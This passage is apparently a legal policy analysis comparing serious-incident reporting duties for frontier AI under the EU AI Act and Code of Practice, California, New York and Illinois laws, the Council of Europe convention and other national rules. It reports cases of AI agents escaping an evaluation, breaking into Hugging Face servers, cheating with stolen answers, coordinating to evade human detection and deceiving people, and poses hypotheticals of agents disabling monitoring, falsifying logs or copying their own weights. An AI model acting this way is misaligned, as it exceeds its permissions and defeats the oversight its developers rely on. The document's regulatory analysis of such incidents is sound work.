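Commitment 9 of the voluntary Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, supplies most of what Article 55 leaves out. Signatories must report when their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed events, which avoids much of the difficulty with models and systems. They must also report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was a cause.

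| Event | Article 73 | Code, Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate deadline |
| serious cybersecurity breach | not listed | 5 days |
| death | 10 days | 10 days |
| infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
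| the period runs from | awareness of the serious incident | awareness of the model's involvement |

The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances. The starting point for its deadlines suits model providers, which may read about an accident long before they discover that the product involved used their model. It also gives a provider that investigates slowly more time to report.

#### The five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches

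The most important addition is the "serious cybersecurity breach", because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include it. The Code's examples are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, by an outsider or by the model itself.

It is unclear whether the Code's five-day rule for breaches adds a reportable event or only sets a deadline. Commitment 9 covers "serious incidents", and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. On a narrow reading, a signatory has to report a breach within five days only if it also causes one of the Act's four harms, and the theft of a model's weights usually would not cause any of them.

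The wider reading is that signatories have promised to report serious breaches whether or not they cause one of the Act's four harms. This seems better, because the list in Commitment 9 already covers those harms separately, and theft of model weights would be a strange example if it hardly ever had to be reported. The Code also calls for an interpretation focused on assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the wider reading applies only to what signatories have promised. It can't enlarge the legal duty in Article 55, which still depends on the Act's definition.

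#### What a signatory reports

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis.

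Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 June that its agent has broken into another company's servers. Its initial report is due by 6 June and an update by 4 July. If it resolves the incident on 10 July, the final report is due by 8 September. Reporting in stages allows for early mistakes. In its first account of its break-ins, Anthropic missed one incident and misjudged the cause. Under the Code, a signatory that makes such errors should correct its report, and the risk of making them is not a reason to delay it.

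The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, and by making it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report problems. This partly addresses the laboratory's problem in the emergency call example. Signatories still rely on other people to pass on what they know, and the Code's chairs recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

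#### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Hennis counts three mentions of near misses in the Code but leaves out one in Commitment 9. Under that commitment, a company reporting a serious incident must include patterns from its monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

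Companies send this data to the AI Office only after a related serious incident, and the initial report doesn't have to include it. A company that had blocked 30 similar attacks before one succeeded might not mention the 30 until its first four-week update.

If near misses lead the company to update its report on the model, the company must finish the update within a "reasonable" time and then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days. But the company decides whether its earlier argument that the risks are acceptable still holds.

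#### The reporting template

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for model providers' reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the information required by Commitment 9. It helps a company organise a report but not decide whether an event qualifies as a serious incident. act legal suggests adding a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since the Code requires all three.

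### Companies that have not signed

A company that has not signed the Code still has the Article 55 duty. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, such as its own procedures for finding and reporting incidents. It is not bound by the Code's fixed deadlines or, on the wider reading, by the promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

If thieves copy a signatory's model weights and the company finds out on 1 June, it should report by 6 June. A company that hasn't signed the Code probably has no duty to report the same theft unless it leads to one of the Act's four harms. If the thieves later used the model to cause a death, that company would have to report without undue delay once it knew of the connection. The Commission might consider ten days a reasonable limit because the Code sets that limit, but the company could argue for more time.

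The July amendment made it harder to remove this difference. The Act had allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU, but the amendment removed that power. The EU explains in a recital that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

Signing the Code does not make it legally binding. If a signatory missed the five-day deadline, the Commission could use this as evidence that the signatory's procedures were inadequate, but it would still have to show a breach of Article 55. That could be difficult if a model's weights were stolen but nobody was harmed.

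### Where another EU law already requires a report

Article 73 limits double reporting in two situations. If a provider of a system for one of the listed high-risk uses already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, and each member state chooses the authority that receives those reports.

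A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) applies the rule to financial firms covered by DORA, the EU's law on their digital resilience. Suppose a bank provides its own credit-scoring system. If a fault in the system causes serious damage to property, the bank reports it under DORA. If the system turns down applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank reports it under the AI Act, because DORA does not cover discrimination.

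If an AI medical scanner misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules and does not have to report it under the AI Act. The manufacturer may have to file an AI Act report if the scanner works much worse for one ethnic group, even if nobody has died.

The rule saves companies work, but AI authorities see fewer incidents as a result. Some equivalent reports may go to a different authority, such as a cybersecurity agency, which might record a power failure without asking whether an AI system caused it. The Act also does not list the laws that count as equivalent, so a company could wrongly assume that another law qualifies and fail to make a required report.

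These limits also apply to reports sent to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), apart from the rule on medical devices, which the office does not supervise. They do not apply to Article 55, so if a model contributes to an incident that meets the Act's definition, its provider must report it to the AI Office even if a bank has already reported it under DORA. This is usually reasonable, because the bank and the provider know different things about what went wrong.

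### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that companies may not have to report future incidents of this kind. OpenAI's notification to the AI Office doesn't prove that it was legally required to report, since a company may report as a precaution.

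For Article 55 to have required the report, five conditions had to be met:

1. OpenAI was the provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. This is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not of the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.
2. The model had systemic risk. GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly did.
3. An AI system had an incident or malfunctioned. The agents clearly did.
4. This led to one of the Act's four harms. The best candidate is an infringement of data protection law, because the agents obtained private data.
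5. The model on the market contributed to that harm.

The last two conditions are the least clearly met. OpenAI's phrase "limited private data" does not show that the data described identifiable people. Even if it did, the Commission's draft interpretation of the definition would require a significant interference with rights on a large scale.

The fifth condition has received less attention. OpenAI says that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Evaluation data is used to test AI models and may not contain personal data. If the research model's agents had already taken all the personal data, the released model may not have contributed to a listed harm. The "but for" test in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would then count against a duty to report.

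One good reply is that the draft guidance does not cover Article 55, and the Commission could treat the whole breach as a single incident involving both models. Another is that the definition includes indirect causes, so it would be enough if the released model's agents had helped the others get in or stay in. Public accounts don't establish whether they did.

Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion about the breach is therefore plausible but not certain. The argument from the Code is stronger because OpenAI has signed it, agents built on a released model carried out a cyberattack, and the Code names cyberattacks as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its initial report was due by 25 July on the wider reading, or by 4 August if only the infringement of data protection law counted.

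Their warning about future incidents is easier to defend, because small changes to the facts could remove the duty.

| Change to the facts | Article 55 | Code, for a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| only the unreleased research model takes part | probably no duty | doubtful, because the Code covers only models within the Act's scope |
| the agents take no personal data | probably no listed harm | report within 5 days on the wider reading |
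| the attack fails | no duty, because nobody is harmed | no incident report, but possibly an update to the report on the model |
| the developer has not signed the Code | still depends on the harm | no commitment |
| the developer never notices | a duty to keep track, but no report in practice | the reporting period never starts |

None of the changes in the first three rows would improve the developer's control over its agents. In the first row, the developer would not have to report because it had not released the model. In the second, whether it had to report would depend on which files the agents happened to find.

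Failing to detect incidents may be the most common problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Under the Code, any reporting period would have begun in August, seven months after the event. The Commission might be able to address such delays through Article 55, which requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. A provider that never searches its records could therefore be in breach even if it reports everything it finds. But the duty covers only serious incidents, and the article doesn't specify how thoroughly a provider must search.

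## Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

The "critical safety incident" is the nearest American equivalent of the AI Act's "serious incident". California introduced the term in SB 53, and New York and Illinois adopted the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a "core regulatory template". The duty to report applies whether or not a model has been released, so which events must be reported depends mainly on the definition.

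### The four entries

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and some further conditions hold.

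Every entry except deception requires actual harm. For stolen weights and loss of control, one person's bodily injury is enough, even if it is minor. If an agent got out of control in a warehouse and a worker sprained a finger, the developer would have to report it in California, but probably not under the AI Act, which requires serious harm to health. But "bodily injury" probably excludes a purely psychological illness, which the European Commission would count if it were serious.

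None of the three laws defines "loss of control". An agent that keeps running after its developer orders it to stop is an obvious case. A less clear case is an agent that exceeds its permissions unnoticed for an hour but would have stopped if told to.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The second and fourth entries both depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which has several parts:

1. There is a "foreseeable and material risk" from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
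2. The risk is of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

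The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The list of conduct makes "catastrophic risk" narrower than the numerical thresholds alone would. If a hospital group used a frontier model to calculate drug doses and an error killed 60 patients, the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. The deaths would probably not result from a "catastrophic risk", so unless the error counted as a loss of control, the developer would not have to report them to any of the three states. Under the AI Act, even one of these deaths could be a serious incident.

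The "single incident" condition matters most for cyberattacks. If an agent does $600 million of damage to one company in March and the same to another in April, the total exceeds $1 billion, but these may count as two incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

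The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about digital losses because they define property as "tangible or intangible", so data and software can count towards the $1 billion threshold. All three laws exclude lost equity value, as the California Assembly's analysis notes for SB 53, so a fall in the developer's share price does not count.

The entry is arguably unclear about how much harm has to follow when a catastrophic risk "materializes". The better reading is that a risk of more than $1 billion in damage materialises only when that damage occurs. Arnold and Llerena read the entry this way and call the result "an exceptionally high bar" for a basic, inexpensive reporting requirement. A regulator could still argue for a lower threshold. If an unsupervised agent attacked a payment network in a way that could have cost billions, but staff limited the damage to $10 million, the regulator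 could argue that the risk materialised when the attack happened and that the entry requires only "harm".

### Deceiving the developer

A developer has to report deception only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques".
2. It uses them against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
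4. The manner in which it happens demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second condition excludes many cases of deception. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to mislead the volunteers running a software project. The institute was running the agent, so on the public facts it wasn't deceiving Anthropic. A coding agent that lies to a paying customer about its work would also fall outside the entry.

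The third condition is easier to justify. Developers design tests to elicit deception from models, and requiring them to report every instance would discourage testing.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, Arnold and Llerena asked whether the three state laws would have required a report on the breach. They ruled out the types of incident that require harm, because nobody was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion, leaving only deception.

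**Deceptive techniques.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving the company. But Arnold and Llerena think the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Bypassing a restriction does not always involve deceiving someone, and early public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

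Arnold and Llerena think the behavior arguably occurred **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The agents were in an evaluation, but one meant to measure their ability to attack software in a controlled environment. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not design it to elicit an attack on a real company, let alone deception.

Arnold and Llerena find **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. Greater skill at autonomous hacking increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in capability. They regard a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries as far from the mass casualties or damage described in the statute.

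They conclude that the answer to whether the laws required a report is "arguably" no, and that it is uncertain at every step.

There is a reasonable case for the opposite answer, especially on catastrophic risk. The definition lists two kinds of conduct that closely resemble the breach: an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. The deception entry does not require harm, so the small losses at Hugging Face don't settle how much risk the agents' behaviour revealed. The agents obtained administrator-level access to servers at a company whose models and datasets many other organisations use, and a more destructive agent with that access might have done far more damage. A regulator would still have to show that harm above the statutory threshold was a foreseeable and material risk, and that the breach demonstrated an increase in that risk. The laws do not specify what baseline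 to measure that increase against.

On this view, the deception requirement is at least as big an obstacle as the catastrophic risk requirement. Breaking out of a test environment clearly subverts controls, but it isn't obviously deceptive without evidence of concealment.

The German wiki may be a better candidate on that point. OpenAI's agents reportedly used the site to exchange advice on avoiding detection by humans. If they were hiding from OpenAI's monitoring, and not only from the site's users, the incident could meet the first two conditions. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether thousands of agents helping one another evade oversight demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, even though they posted on a little-used website.

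Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the entry is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether an agent was deceptive, or whether its behaviour indicates a greater danger to the public, without a detailed investigation. Mandatory reporting is supposed to produce that information, but under these laws a developer needs much of it to know whether it has to report.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

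Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, just before the Hugging Face breach. Neither it nor New York's act was in force when any of the 2026 agent incidents happened. The reporting rules differ more than the definitions do:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
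| Frontier developer reports to | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Period starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did | learns enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
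| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State's first annual summary | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 | by 1 January 2029 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's 72-hour period "considerably shorter" than California's. The difference can be wider still because the two periods may start at different times. California does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that the period starts only once its investigation confirms that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the period may start days or weeks earlier, when the facts first support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

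New York's wording leaves some doubt about when the reporting period begins. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified text of the act's reporting section, joins the two starting points, determination and reasonable belief, with "or". A developer that had strong evidence on Monday but made its formal determination on Friday might claim that the period began on Friday. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless, so a court would more likely apply whichever date came first.

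OpenAI connected its security alert to Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. If the breach had been a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it that day, the company's report to California would have been due by 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July.

Under the 24-hour rule, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, but only if a "critical safety incident" poses the danger. For example, the developer must act within 24 hours if an out-of-control agent has injured one person and is about to injure others. If the agent hasn't injured anyone yet, there is usually no critical safety incident, so the rule does not apply unless the agent's behaviour meets the deception entry. Other laws might still require a warning.

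The report can be brief. It mainly contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, whereas the EU's Code of Practice calls for regular updates and a root cause analysis. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a report would omit how hard it was for the agents to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

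Members of the public can also report incidents, and the authorities may review their reports. All three states exempt developers' reports from their public records laws and instead publish anonymised totals. California's first summary may show whether developers reported any critical safety incidents in 2026, but not necessarily which ones.

### New York's earlier definition

New York first planned to use a different term, "safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues write that the earlier version of the RAISE Act tied this term to a threshold of "critical harm": the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. But according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, the incidents companies had to report could include breaches by outsiders and "alarming behavior from the models themselves".

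These descriptions are compatible if an event only had to indicate a danger of critical harm, not cause it. On that reading, the theft of a dangerous model's weights or an escape like the one at OpenAI could have been reportable before anybody was hurt. New York's final definition is wider in one respect, because its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people instead of 100, but it seems to provide less early warning overall.

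The change came out of a negotiation between Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. They agreed that she would sign the original bill and the legislature would then amend it. She signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one, effective 1 January 2027.

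The amendments also reduced the penalties. The bill that eWeek described allowed fines of up to $30 million. The final act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in Illinois.

New York kept or added some provisions that California lacks. One lets the new office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. The office could ask for the details that the brief initial report omits. It might also try to require reports on near misses, although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition and that a rule cannot override it. Neither California's nor Illinois's section on incident reporting contains a comparable power.

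### Compliance through federal rules

All three laws allow a developer to follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the state has approved it. In California this works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
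2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard.
3. As long as the developer meets that standard, it also complies with the state's reporting section. If it fails to, it violates state law.

The federal document doesn't need to be binding, so a developer could turn voluntary federal guidance into an enforceable duty by choosing to rely on it.

The federal rule also doesn't have to require developers to send reports to the state, so California might not receive a report on an incident that its own law covers. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of any federal report when they file it. All three states may pass incident reports to the federal government, but none has to.

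Illinois is stricter. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits of a large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. But a developer can satisfy the whole act by following a qualifying rule, whereas in California and New York the clause covers only incident reporting. Illinois also requires its agency to designate qualifying rules ("shall"), while the other two states make designation optional ("may").

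These clauses are mostly preparation for a law that Congress has not yet passed.

### Attempts to displace the state laws

Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call pre-emption. As of late November 2026, no federal statute had done this to the three frontier-AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts by the executive branch:

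- In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

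The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law in this way. No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, which is not a frontier-model law, but the state replaced it before a court ruled. The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53. The Colorado case suggests that a lawsuit can pressure a state to weaken its law even without a ruling.

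Congress is a more serious threat to the state definitions because it clearly can pre-empt them. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably have covered all three acts.

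The same representatives' more specific FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A court might have to decide whether "new" covers a law already in force, such as California's. On 19 November, Trahan instead called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

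It would be hard to apply that test to incident reporting. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report but covered near misses, New York's 72-hour deadline would be more protective, while its definition of an incident would be less so. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

### Three events under the state laws and the AI Act

The definitions in the state laws and the AI Act leave out different events. In this table, the model exceeds every compute threshold and is on the EU market.

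| Event | The three state laws | AI Act, Article 55 | EU Code of Practice, for a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is injured | no report | probably no report | report within 5 days, on the wider reading |
| a model deceives its developer and no harm follows | report if every condition is met | no report | no incident report |
| a chatbot's advice leads to one death | probably no report | report without undue delay | report within 10 days |

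If thieves steal a model's weights and use the model to injure someone a year later, the developer must report the theft to the states once it learns of the connection. Even if the model is worth more than $1 billion and copying a file counts as a loss of intangible property, the theft would not normally require an earlier report, because a theft by human hackers does not involve the model doing anything on the catastrophic-risk list. The argument for an earlier report would be stronger if the model copied itself out of the developer's servers, since it would have evaded the developer's control.

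If a coding agent turns off its monitoring software and falsifies the log during ordinary work, it has deceived its developer outside a test. The developer's duty to report this to the states depends on whether it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It probably doesn't if the agent was hiding a failed software test, but the case for reporting is much stronger if the agent was collecting passwords to the company's main servers. Neither act meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because neither causes one of the four harms it lists.

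Suppose a chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to take a fatal dose of a drug. Under the AI Act, the provider would have to report the death if a chatbot malfunction probably led to it. In California, New York and Illinois, one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so the developer would have to report it only if the chatbot's advice amounted to "loss of control of a frontier model". A regulator could argue that a chatbot trained to refuse such requests was out of control when it complied. But most people would call that a dangerous fault rather than a loss of control, because the developer could still have corrected the chatbot or switched it off.

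## The Council of Europe convention and national laws beyond the EU and the United States

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty between governments, so it places no duties directly on companies. It defines an AI system almost exactly as the AI Act does. The definition helps determine which companies have duties under the AI Act, but under the convention it determines which activities a government must keep consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Whether a developer must report an incident depends on the EU or national law that puts the treaty into effect.

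### Public authorities and private companies

The Council of Europe convention (2024) covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to its explanatory report, the lifecycle runs from design to retirement and includes, for example, model building, fine-tuning and testing. On paper, this is broader than the AI Act, under which most duties begin when a product reaches the market.

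Under Article 3, governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other private companies, governments must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. According to the explanatory report, the second option doesn't necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough.

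The whole convention applies when a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, even if a contractor runs the system. If a bank uses similar software for loans, its customers might have the same protections in one country and only a voluntary industry code in another. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

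Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that this lack of clarity threatens legal certainty, especially because private companies play such a large part in developing and deploying AI. This criticism applies especially to frontier models, since nearly all their developers are private companies. The Council of Europe defends flexibility in general terms, on the grounds that the countries that negotiated the treaty have diverse legal systems and use AI in many different ways.

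### Security, defence and research

Two of the convention's three exclusions concern defence and national security. National defence is entirely outside its scope. Governments are also "not required" to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, though these activities must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because the explanatory report says the convention still covers ordinary policing and the non-security uses of systems intended for both security and other purposes. But the treaty does not define national security interests, which leaves governments a lot of room to decide what qualifies.

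The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing is done in a way that has "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This wording fits the 2026 agent incidents better than the AI Act's. Under the AI Act, a regulator has to argue that an accidental escape was a real-world test or a way of supplying the model, whereas the convention's exception requires only that the test could have interfered with someone's rights, such as the privacy of people whose data an agent might take. The exception therefore also covers near misses. An actual escape would be good evidence that a test had this potential, even if the developer argued that a sealed test had none.

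### Duties on risk and remedies

Article 16 requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Governments must also consider whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, Articles 14 and 15 require governments to ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. Those people must have enough information to contest a decision and must be able to complain to an authority. Article 26 requires an independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources.

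If the city's housing system wrongly stopped payments to 2,000 families, the families would be entitled to an explanation they could use to challenge the decision. The government would need a way to identify and address the problem. But the convention would not require the city or its contractor to report the error to a regulator by any deadline.

### No category for incidents or general-purpose models

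Neither the treaty nor its explanatory report defines a serious incident or has separate rules for general-purpose or frontier models. The nearest concept is an "adverse impact" on human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which overlaps only partly with the AI Act's four harms. An agent that wrecks a factory's machinery could cause a serious incident under the Act without much effect on anyone's human rights. An AI-run disinformation campaign could damage an election, and so have an adverse impact under the convention, without clearly causing any of the four harms.

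The convention does require two kinds of reporting, both by governments. Under Article 24, each government must describe what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Under Article 25, governments must exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that arise in research, even research that the convention otherwise excludes. A government could therefore warn others about an escaped agent, but the convention doesn't require companies to tell governments about one.

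The omission looks deliberate. The explanatory report lists the AI Act and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI among the texts the negotiators took into account, so they knew that other rules singled out the most capable models. They also described the convention as a framework that later instruments could supplement. For now, national law has to specify which events must be reported, how serious they must be, which models are covered, who reports and how quickly.

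### Status and application in the EU

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and the EU's, on 15 May 2026, is still the only one. The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Once the fifth ratification is made, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month, so even if four more countries ratified in December 2026, it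 would not be in force until 1 April 2027.

The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act to apply the convention to private companies. The declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, but does not mention developing or testing them. If an agent built on an unreleased model escaped from a test and took personal data, the convention's research exclusion probably would not apply, but the AI Act's might. The EU would then have to meet its treaty obligations through other laws, such as the GDPR, which the declaration allows.

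The convention could also affect how courts read the AI Act, because EU courts try to interpret EU legislation consistently with treaties the EU has joined. Once the convention is in force, the Commission could cite it to support a narrow reading of the Act's exemption for testing, though the Act's duties for models would still apply only to models on the market.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

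The broadest evidence on national reporting rules comes from the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India and Kenya, so it leaves out the United States and China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions directed at general-purpose AI or the risks specific to it. They read the original texts, using AI for much of the extraction and some of the translation, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. For incident reporting, they used the OECD's definition of a serious incident and looked for four elements: someone to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only when a completed search found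 no relevant provision.

The incident-reporting part of the database has 105 records, of which 27 are operative provisions and 78 are confirmed absences. Most of the absences are probably documents that contain no reporting duty, rather than jurisdictions without one, since the researchers examined 101 legal and policy documents but only twenty jurisdictions.

| Provisions on reporting serious incidents | Number |
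|---|---|
| operative provisions | 27 |
| with a deadline in hours or days | 6 |
| with no stated consequence for not reporting | 19 |
| with both a deadline and a consequence | 3 |
| addressed to the provider of a model or system | 9 |
| addressed to a provider, binding and in force | 3, all in EU law |

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and the other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

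The figure of 27 may overstate coverage, because "operative" includes recommendations and even provisions in a Brazilian bill that has not passed. The researchers generally excluded rules that apply to all technology, so the 78 absences may exaggerate the gaps. A country with no AI reporting duty may still require companies to report cyberattacks or data breaches. The researchers also acknowledge that their framework draws on the AI Act and the OECD's definitions, which partly explains why the EU's coverage looks the most complete.

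Similarly, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report produced for the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information available up to 31 August 2026. The report defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury, infrastructure disruption, infringement of rights or property loss, and does not require them to be serious. It defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold. These are working definitions for research and do not require any company to report incidents.

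### Five national approaches

South Korea, Japan, Brazil, India and Israel define reportable events very differently. The first South Korea row and the second Brazil row describe proposals.

| Rule | Event | Who reports | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, draft safety notice | serious incident involving high-performance AI | operator of the AI | 7 days | draft |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | AI incident that risks becoming systemic and has happened or may happen | financial company | immediately | voluntary |
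| Brazil, court resolution | adverse event involving generative AI in the courts | public bodies in the judiciary | 72 hours | binding |
| Brazil, AI bill | serious incident | providers, among others | left to a sectoral authority | not passed |
| Japan, procurement guideline | AI incident in government | public bodies and their suppliers | no fixed period | not legally enforceable |
| India, cybersecurity guidelines | cyber incidents, including AI-assisted exploitation | deployers and suppliers | 6 hours | guidance on an existing duty |
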